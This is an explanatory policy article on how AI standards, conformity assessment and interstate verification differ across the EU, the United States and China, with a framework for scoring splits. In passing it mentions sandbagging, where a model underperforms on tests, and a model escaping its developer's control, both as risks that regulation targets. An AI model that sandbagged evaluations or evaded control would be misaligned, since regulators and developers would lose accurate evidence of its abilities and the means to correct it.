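# Fragmentation of AI standards and verification regimes between rival regions

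## What standards, certificates and inspections do

AI standards are technical documents that set out how organisations should build, manage or test artificial intelligence systems. Along with laws, test laboratories, auditors and regulators, they are meant to give people who did not build a system some reason to trust it. The European Union, the United States and China are each setting up their own arrangements, and they have no agreed way to check one another's AI development.

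A standard, as the term is used here, is a published technical document that sets out how to make, manage or test something. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract relies on it. The EU regulation on European standardisation (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines a standard as a specification from a recognised standards body "with which compliance is not compulsory". Lawmakers rarely know how best to test a new technology, so they tend to state an aim and leave the method to specialists. This is why several bodies are involved in the steps between a law and a certificate.

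### From a law to a test result

One example of a requirement is that a developer must find out whether its AI model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. This requirement is easiest to trace in the EU, because most of the steps there are in writing.

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, and its Article 55 requires companies to test the most capable general-purpose models they provide on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Since August 2025 companies have had to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the wording given in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. This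 includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Article 55 does not specifically require tests for cyberattacks, and it sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

This detail would normally come from a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. None exists yet for these models, so Article 55 allows companies to rely on a code of practice until one does. Independent experts drafted the code, and according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and satisfy the Commission by some other means.

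The code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is "cyber offence". This is the risk that a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks significantly easier, for instance by finding software flaws or writing programs that exploit them.

The chapter also requires testers to be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they have in mind, since a half-hearted attempt would make a dangerous model look harmless. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability. They should, as appropriate, get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Qualified outsiders must also run evaluations, unless the model is no riskier than one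 the company can already treat as safe, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.

Suppose the model completes 12 of 50 simulated break-ins (illustrative numbers). Neither the Act nor the code sets a passing score, and the company compares the result with risk tiers it has defined itself. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in July 2025 that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, which makes it hard to change the threshold when a launch is near. Two companies could therefore report the same score and draw different conclusions from it, even under the same rules.

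The company then gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company must explain how the tests worked and how the testers scored them, justify the decision to proceed, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.

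For this requirement, the process ends when a regulator receives a report, and nobody certifies that the model is safe from misuse by hackers.

### Where certificates come from

Certificates fall under a different part of the AI Act and result from conformity assessment, the procedure by which a company, or a body that checks it, shows that a product or organisation meets set requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act requires this only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for biometric identification, hiring and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, whereas Article 55 applies to models based on how capable they are.

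A company that sells face-recognition software shows what the rest of the path looks like. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the first stages:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies. For high-risk AI it has asked for standards in ten areas, among them risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the text. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write.
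3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is cited, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means it is assumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The company could still be in breach, but an authority that thinks so then has to prove it. CSET attributes the same effect to the code of practice. That looks like a mistake, because the Commission describes the presumption as unique to harmonised standards, and Article 55 treats a code only as a way to demonstrate compliance.

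Harmonised standards also give the face-recognition company a choice. If it applies them fully, Jacobs and colleagues explain, it may either assess itself or go to a notified body, an organisation that the state has authorised to check products against EU law. Without them it must use a notified body, although the Commission can also issue "common specifications" that serve the same purpose as the standards. The notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documents and issues a certificate if they meet the requirements. For a biometric system such as this one, a certificate lasts at most four years under Article 44, as reproduced on SpringLex's *Article 44 Certificates* page. A national accreditation body monitors the private organisations that do the checking.

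Providers of most other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including those for hiring and education, assess their own systems with no outside check. Where private bodies do the checking, they have contracts with the companies they assess, which Jacobs and colleagues report as a common criticism among legal scholars. Systems described as conforming to EU rules can therefore have had quite different amounts of outside scrutiny, and a foreign regulator deciding whether to accept that description would want to know how much a given system had.

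CEN and CENELEC adopted the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company could comply fully without measuring whether a model can break into a network. The planned cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems would not require that measurement either, because it concerns whether an AI system can withstand an attack, not whether it can assist one.

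### Who writes the standards

Standards bodies work at national, European and international level. The main international bodies for AI are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Their members are national bodies, so American, Chinese and European experts sit on the same committees. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write the European standards. The European Commission and the European Free Trade Association have mandated only around 30% of these, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*.

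When CEN publishes a European standard, its national members must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, normally within six months according to CEN's *Date of withdrawal*. International standards can have the same effect, because the Vienna Agreement lets ISO and CEN approve the same text together. *FAQs on the Vienna Agreement*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, explains that the text then becomes a national standard for every CEN member. The Frankfurt Agreement is a parallel arrangement between CEN-CENELEC and IEC.

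Countries outside Europe have no such automatic step. ANSI's document describes simultaneous adoption by all ISO members as an ideal. A country can help write an international standard, vote for it and then keep using its own.

Europe does not always adopt international standards. The European Commission says it prefers to build on them where it can, but it decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing ISO and IEC standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match what the AI Act requires. It asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. A company with customers around the world may now want to meet both. This is a small instance of divergence, and it arose without any quarrel between governments.

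A voluntary standard can gain force by being cited in the Official Journal. A legislature can also make a standard compulsory by writing it into law, and buyers can require one by contract. If a bank buys AI software only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, suppliers that want its business must meet the standard even though the law doesn't require it.

### Two meanings of verification

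Everything so far concerns a regulator or auditor checking a company. People who work on arms control and international security use "verification" to mean interstate verification, in which one state finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. A "verification regime" is the set of rules, bodies and techniques used for either purpose, so it helps to ask which one a writer means.

Two invented cases show why success at checking companies does not carry over.

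Suppose an American developer tests a new model for help with cyberattacks, outside evaluators confirm the results, and the AI Office in Brussels accepts the report, so the check on the company has worked. If the United States and China had also agreed not to build AI for attacks on each other's power grids, China could learn almost nothing from the report about whether the United States was keeping its word. EU rules keep the report confidential, and even the AI Office's copy may have gaps, because the Future of Life Institute text of the code allows redactions required by national security laws that apply to the company. Most importantly, the report covers a model that a company sells in Europe, so it would not cover one that a government agency builds for its own use.

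In the second case, two states agree to cap the compute used to train any single model. The first state's regulator audits every AI company on its territory, finds them all under the cap and publishes the certificates. The second state still doesn't know whether there is an undeclared data centre or whether the regulator is telling the truth. An ordinary audit relies on the regulator being independent of the company, but here the regulator belongs to the state whose compliance is in doubt.

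An interstate check therefore needs evidence that the other side could not easily fake or withhold. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, for example with special hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides trust. Their analysis makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. The hardware and the shared facility would still have to be built.

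Successful verification between states also does not replace the regulator's work. Even if inspectors proved that both states had respected the compute ceiling, a hospital or a bank would still not know whether a particular model was safe to use.

### The regions and the question

The three main regions regulate AI differently. The EU has one broad AI law that binds anyone who sells into its market, the United States has no federal equivalent and relies more on voluntary commitments and state laws, and China regulates particular AI services through national rules. Many other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, trade with all three and have their own approaches. In the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* (2026), Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, describes the British approach as principles-based guidance that each regulator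 applies in its own sector. He sees "very substantial inconsistencies" among the new national laws, along with some emerging shared principles. These other countries may matter a great deal to the outcome because they could help form blocs. A bloc is a group of states that align their AI rules, suppliers or security policy around one power, so differences in law alone do not create one.

Any judgement about where the fragmentation of AI standards is heading will involve two kinds of statement, scenarios and forecasts. A scenario describes one coherent way the future could unfold, without giving a probability. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, so someone can score it later.

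The question is whether these regimes will split so far that evidence of safety from one bloc is no longer usable or accepted in another, and what a government, company or standards body should do about it before the answer is known. The first step is to define a split, because regions with different rules can still share evidence. The second is to establish what each region now requires, where rivals still cooperate and how far one state could check another. It makes sense to weigh the forces that push states together or apart, and to build scenarios from them, only after those two steps. The scenarios must lead to forecasts with dates and probabilities, which then inform the choice among governance options.

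## Deciding what would count as a split

To judge whether two regions' AI regimes have split, it is better to look at what happens to a piece of evidence, such as a test report or a certificate, when a company takes it from one region to the other than to compare the text of their rules. Two regions can rely on each other's test reports despite having different rules, or reject each other's certificates despite having almost identical ones.

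### Difference, incompatibility and non-recognition

Take an invented company that sells software for finding tumours in medical scans. All the numbers in its story are illustrative.

Difference means only that the two regions' texts vary. One region might require a test on 1,000 scans and the other a test on 2,000. The company can then run the larger test and send both regulators the same report. The management standards ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are probably a real example, since a company can follow both. The Commission did not choose the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act, but that standard is now also a European one, listed as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on standard.md (2026), the website of Moldova's standards institute.

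Two sets of rules are incompatible when no single product can satisfy both, as when one region requires the software to keep a record of every scan for two years and the other requires it to delete the record after 30 days. The company can build a version for each region, but each regulator may then learn very little from a test of the other region's version.

Non-recognition means an authority in one region refuses evidence from the other. Both regions might ask for the same test on the same number of scans, but one regulator accepts results only from laboratories in its own territory. The company can leave its product unchanged but has to pay for the test twice.

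Only incompatibility and non-recognition count as a split. Incompatibility means one bloc can't use another's evidence of safety, and non-recognition means it doesn't accept that evidence. If the rules merely differ, one bloc can still use and accept evidence from another.

Enough differences between standards might keep a small company out of a market just as well as a refusal would, but the two problems need different remedies. A crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one standard onto those of another, can reduce the extra work that differences create, but it doesn't help when a regulator won't read foreign reports. The boundary is fuzzy. If the "extra work" means repeating the whole test, the original evidence wasn't usable, and the case counts as incompatibility however similar the texts look.

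### Six layers

Regions can agree on one part of a regime and clash on another, so it makes sense to inspect six layers separately.

| Layer | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Do terms such as "AI system" and "bias" mean the same thing? | Definitions in laws and standards |
| Management systems | Do companies have to organise and document their work in the same way? | Management standards and their national versions |
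| Test methods | Would the same model get comparable results in both places? | Test protocols and results for models that both sides have tested |
| Risk thresholds | Does the same result lead to the same decision? | Laws, codes and companies' safety policies |
| Acceptance of certificates | Does an authority or buyer on one side accept the other side's certificates? | Recognition agreements and decisions on individual products |
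| Interstate verification | Does each state let the other check its conduct and accept the findings? | Agreements and inspection records |

For each pair of blocs, a layer scores 0 if the two sides share the rule or accept each other's evidence, 1 if they differ but someone can map one side onto the other, and 2 if they contradict each other or one side refuses to accept the other's evidence. Only a 2 counts as a split. The scorer should record whether the split is an incompatibility or a refusal, because changing the rules can resolve an incompatibility but may not end a refusal.

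A score of 1 depends on the kind of work that Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis (2024) did in *Mapping Data Governance Requirements*. They compared Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers the data used to build high-risk systems, with ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning. They broke both texts into single requirements and recorded who had to do what and how binding the wording was, using ISO's four levels: requirement, recommendation, permission and possibility. Then they linked the matching items and labelled each link to show whether the ISO item satisfied the legal one completely or partially, or differed from it in binding force or definition.

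The paper's mapping contains full matches, partial matches and both sorts of difference, so the two texts differ but can be mapped to each other. The paper leaves evaluation of the mapping to later work. No authority has to accept an academic mapping. A mapping like this can justify a score of 1 for management systems or test methods, but it can't justify any score for acceptance of certificates, because that depends on what authorities do.

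The scorer should leave some layers blank. The EU, for example, has no official passing score for cyberattack tests, so there is no European threshold to compare with others. Two states that have never agreed to inspect each other have no agreement under which to refuse an inspection. Scoring either case 2 would make the gap look like a conflict, and scoring it 0 would make it look like alignment. One side may also recognize the other without being recognized in return, so the scorer should record each direction and use the worse score in the total.

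### Why the total misleads

Suppose someone scores three invented blocs, A, B and C, with these illustrative results:

| Layer | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0 |
| Management systems | 1 | 0 |
| Test methods | 1 | 0 |
| Risk thresholds | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptance of certificates | 1 | 2 |
| Interstate verification | 1 | 2 |
| Total (maximum 12) | 6 | 6 |

Blocs A and B do everything a little differently, which is a nuisance for everyone but not a split. Their definitions differ, so the tumour-software company needs a crosswalk to match one set to the other. B's authority accepts a certificate from A after one supplementary test. The two blocs' inspectors use different techniques to check a shared agreement, but they can translate each other's findings.

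Blocs A and C are less close than their shared vocabulary, management standard and test suggest. A allows the software to miss at most 2% of tumours, while C allows at most 2% false alarms. No existing system meets both limits, because making the software more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms. C's authority refuses every certificate from A, and neither bloc admits the other's inspectors.

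Six layers with three possible scores each give 729 profiles, and 141 of them total 6. Only one of the 141, the row of six ones, contains no 2, the score for a contradiction or refusal. Any total above 6 must include at least one 2, but a total of 2 can include one as well. A pair that shares everything except recognition of certificates would total 2 and look much less divided than A and B, even though its companies would have to repeat every certification.

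Adding the scores also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, and there is no reason to think it is. The layers don't matter equally to everyone either. An exporter may care mostly about certificates, and a defence ministry about interstate verification. The profile should come first, showing which layers scored 2, and the total is secondary at best.

### The Chinese-led data standard in Europe

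These distinctions matter for a claim that Chinese officials made in November 2026. At a press conference held by China's market regulator on 24 November, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that relevant EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 and called it an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in the EU. The Beijing News (新京报) ran the story as *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026), roughly "Market regulator: EU adopts international AI data-quality standard led by China". Two days later, *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), from the financial outlet Yicai (第一财经), carried a similar statement from China's National Data Administration, which referred to more than 30 European countries.

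The adoption is real, but CEN approved the European version on 18 May 2025, 18 months before the press conference, according to the version's opening pages in iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025). JTC 21 took over the international text "without any modification", and national standards bodies in 34 countries had until November 2025 to adopt it, which presumably explains the "more than 30". Seven of the 34 countries, including Britain and Türkiye, are outside the EU.

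Europe also treated the Chinese-led text like the rest of its series. The May 2025 list on standard.md (2025) shows parts 1 to 4 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series arriving together, covering terminology, quality measures, management requirements and the process framework that China led. National adoption followed as usual. For example, *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue page from the German standards body DIN, lists the German version of part 4 as current.

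A company would most want to know whether following the standard brings a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and the European evidence suggests it does not. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body has a field for related EU laws, and in EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that field reads "None" for part 4. By contrast, the iTeh Standards entry for EN 18286 links that standard to the AI Act and to two formal requests from the Commission. When CEN-CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, they called it the first standard in support of the Act, which would be wrong if part 4 had already played that role for a year. Catalogues can lag behind the law, and only a citation in the Official Journal settles the matter, but these sources are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

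The content of part 4 also makes it a poor candidate. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Joint Research Centre (JRC, the Commission's in-house science service), sets out what the Act needs from standards. Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and part 4's scope covers "general common organizational approaches" and guidance on the data-quality process. The JRC also found that existing ISO and IEC work left out aspects of Article 10. Standards for the Act have to tie data measures to the risks an AI system poses to people's health, safety and rights, while the international texts mostly protect the aims of the organisation using AI.

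Europe is therefore writing its own data standard, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. *AI ACT and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists it as still in development. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard will contain requirements as well as guidance, and will define ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. James Davenport, who convenes the working group, outlined a June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft ties dataset governance directly to Article 10 and has sections on debiasing data and on data poisoned by attackers.

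ISO/IEC 5259-4 can fairly be called a "technical reference", but "adopted by the EU" is misleading because CEN, whose members extend well beyond the EU, adopted it as a voluntary standard. A company can use it to organise its data work and cite it in its documents, but would still have to show by other means that it meets Article 10. The standard's status could improve slightly if it becomes one of the documents that the JRC expects the core harmonised standards to refer to for detailed guidance.

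On the six-layer scale, the case supports a 0 between Europe and China for this one piece of the management layer, provided that Chinese companies follow the same standard text at home, which neither announcement mentions. The score for certificates stays blank because the case doesn't involve a European authority accepting or refusing a Chinese assessment of data quality. A shared text makes acceptance easier, but the authority would still have to decide whether to accept the assessment.

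### What existing measures count

Most attempts to track AI rules count documents. One example is AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and other governance texts that CSET maintains. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of using large language models to classify more than 950 AGORA documents by the risks, industries and other AI concepts they cover. CSET reports that the project found the most coverage in three sectors, public administration, scientific research and national security, and that AI welfare and risks from several AI systems interacting were among the least covered risks.

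MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* is useful for finding neglected subjects, but it is little help in judging whether blocs are splitting, because two laws can both cover cybersecurity and still contradict each other. The map warns that its roughly 1,000 documents are mostly American, in English and only proposed, and it cautions against treating them as representative of the world. A surge of bills in Washington that never pass could therefore look like a change in global governance. The map also reports biases in the models' classifications.

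Digital Policy Alert tracks individual measures more closely. Its entry for EN 18286 gives the dates of adoption and entry into force, the policy area and 27 implementing countries. Someone counting countries with AI testing rules would get 27 from that one standard. The entry has no field for whether a regulator in Washington or Beijing accepts evidence produced under the standard.

Counting standards has the opposite problem, because it can make agreement look like divergence. The Luxembourg data sheet lists 18 published standards for JTC 21 and 44 for the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. These totals don't show that Europe has adopted at least five of the international texts: ISO/IEC 42001 and the four parts of ISO/IEC 5259.

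Country indexes are meant to measure more than what official documents say. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes one, the AGILE Index, which compares the legal frameworks, institutions and safeguards of more than 40 countries. It shows that some countries have strong strategy papers and weak enforcement, which a count of laws would miss. But it assesses each country separately, and two countries with excellent scores can still refuse to recognize each other's certificates.

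In *The AI Triad*, Lin, Hua and Ying (2026) make the boldest claim of divergence. They argue that the United States, China and the EU are building three AI ecosystems that may become increasingly incompatible, with differences in system architecture, data rules, the movement of researchers and application platforms. According to ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge*, they drew on policy documents from all three, benchmark scores for 13 models, figures on chip supply and patents, and records of nearly 500,000 research papers.

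The study's figures do show some different strengths between the regions. About 68% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, and China produces around 40% of AI research papers. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was limited to 7-nanometre processes while TSMC in Taiwan was using 3-nanometre ones. The benchmark scores, if anything, suggest that the regions' models perform similarly. On a composite scale of 100, GPT-4 got 95, Claude 3 got 94, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 got 90 and the French model Mistral Large 2 got 89. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores describe an earlier generation, and a six-point gap would hardly show three incompatible technologies anyway.

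None of these figures can establish a split in the sense used here. Those on chips, patents and researchers are better evidence of what might cause one. The part of the argument about data rules bears most directly on evidence of safety. If privacy or security law stops a company from sending test records abroad, a foreign regulator can't check the results or use them as evidence, even when both sides use the same test. To show that this is happening, a researcher would need actual cases of blocked records, because benchmark scores and publication counts don't record them.

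A dataset to detect a split would have a row for each time a company presented evidence from one bloc to an authority or buyer in another. Each row would list the product and the standard behind the evidence, along with whether the recipient accepted the evidence, asked for more tests or refused it, and why. A company that expects a refusal may never apply, so a year with no recorded refusals could mean that recognition works well or that exporters have given up. The dataset would therefore also need to include the number of companies that applied.

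## What the EU, the United States and China now require

Suppose a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in Europe, the United States and mainland China in November 2026. It used 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations to train the model and earns €10 billion a year. It also sells a hiring tool, based on the same model, that ranks job applications. Few real developers are in this position, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Chinese developers that let anyone download their models come closest.

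European law mostly concerns how the company assessed and reduced the model's risks. The American state laws put more weight on what the company has published about those risks, while the Chinese rules put more weight on what the model tells the public.

### The model in Europe

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Providers must also tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do.

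The company's training run was well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the law presumes that its model carries systemic risk. Under Article 55, the company must therefore test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Releasing the model under an open licence would not remove these duties. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (roughly, "European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement", 2026), open-source developers can be exempt from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

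Models already on the market when these duties began in August 2025 have a transitional period. The invented company's new model does not qualify for it, although an older model that the company still sells might.

An AI company can sign the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have done. The code has chapters on safety, transparency and copyright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms in its recitals that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which contradicts CSET's account.

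The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct a problem. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the invented company, the maximum would be €300 million.

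The AI Office used these powers within a month, sending its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries and had not joined informal talks with the office. Arab48 instead links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security measures, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. Arab48 also reports that Chinese companies received requests, so European supervision already reaches developers from both the United States and China.

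It is less clear what would happen to a company that ignored such a request. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to models, Mondaq says that nobody has to answer a simple request, although a company that does answer can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, a request under Article 91 must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August.

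A request for information does not mean the Commission has found a breach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These early steps do not yet show how it will judge the answers.

The EU AI Office may also lack the capacity to judge them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus, which became law after the Lawfare article was written, gives the office more systems to supervise, and its recitals call on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

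Since 2 August 2026, the EU has also required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market by that date had until 2 December to comply. The invented company's model was new, so the company had to mark its output from the first day.

On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A general image generator can break this rule even if its maker never intended such use. It does so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The company would therefore want records of how well its filters and refusals work. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or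 7% of turnover.

### The hiring tool and the Omnibus delays

The hiring tool falls under the rules for high-risk systems, which the company has more time to meet. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

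The Commission first proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. The rules could therefore take effect before all the standards are ready.

If the company lawfully sells the tool in the EU before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once it significantly changes the design. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives developers a reason to launch early, though a company that keeps replacing the model behind its tool may find it hard to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

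National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore supervise both of the invented company's products. It can inspect premises, order the company to explain how the tool works and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for this company.

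Under one clause of the AI Act, the AI Office may use the information it collects about such systems only for the purposes of the Act, and it shares what it learns from monitoring with authorities in the member states. The clause does not mention foreign regulators, so an American or Chinese authority that wanted the same records would probably have to get them from the company.

### What EN 18286 covers

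The company can already prepare for the high-risk rules with EN 18286, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. That system must include procedures for monitoring a product after sale and reporting serious incidents, as Articles 72 and 73 require, so the standard covers those too. Complying with the standard does not show that the product meets Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to set out separately how it will meet each of those requirements.

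EN 18286 also doesn't help with the frontier model itself, because Article 17 doesn't apply to general-purpose models. In *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) of BSI, a British standards and certification company, considered whether providers with no high-risk systems could use the standard. They judged that auditors could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for such a provider and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16%, including the strategy for complying with the law, lose their meaning. Such a provider could use the standard as a management tool but not to show that it complies with the Act.

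Many companies already have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and that standard overlaps a good deal with EN 18286. Both cover leadership, planning, staff competence, documents and internal review. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines whether the organisation manages AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 auditor examines whether the management system keeps each AI system in line with the EU AI Act.

Willy Tadema, in *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have* (2026), explains why a certificate for the international standard does not bring a presumption of conformity. Tadema, a Dutch government adviser who works on the European standards, points to three differences:

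- "Quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the AI Act. In traditional quality management it means meeting the needs of customers and other interested parties.
- Risk means harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company cannot set it off against its own objectives.
- Requirements for each stage of a system's life are binding. ISO/IEC 42001 covers part of the same ground, but as controls from which a company selects.

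An annex to EN 18286 maps the standard's clauses to ISO/IEC 42001. The widest gap is in AI system development, which has a whole clause in the European standard and whose only match in the international one is a single, much narrower subclause. Naderi and colleagues also find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to the Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with authorities. The hiring company could therefore reuse much of its existing management system but would need new records for the tool itself.

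BSI's slides need some care as a source because the company sells certification. In one slide, BSI claims that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need an outside assessment. Smith correctly writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that self-assessment is available for most high-risk systems, including the hiring tool.

The Commission asked for standards on ten topics, and EN 18286 deals with one. BSI's slides list these drafts for most of the others:

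| Subject | AI Act article | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

The slides show no draft for the tenth topic, conformity assessment. The Omnibus adds more work by requiring the Commission to ask for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and with laws on products such as medical devices at the same time.

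Until the Commission cites the missing standards, a company's management system can be presumed sound, but its hiring tool can't be presumed accurate or secure. The company would have to choose its own tests for accuracy and security and justify that choice. Other companies could choose different tests, so knowing that a tool's maker follows EN 18286 would tell a foreign buyer little about the tool's accuracy.

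### The United States

No general US federal law requires the invented company to test its model before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In 2024 NIST published a companion document for generative AI, which is also voluntary.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let the institute test major models before and after release. Such testing can reveal dangers a developer has missed, and government testers may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company does not. But companies do not need CAISI's approval to release a model.

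The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't make this a legal duty. The accord isn't a statute, so a company that broke its promise to follow it would not be violating federal law.

In the United States, the binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical company meets both conditions.

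The company must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These risks include expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. When the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

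California requires a company to follow the framework it has published, which makes the company's promises enforceable, but the state does not prescribe the tests or set a passing score. The framework must also describe how the company takes account of national and international standards. This gives NIST's voluntary documents some influence, because a company cannot ignore them without disclosing it.

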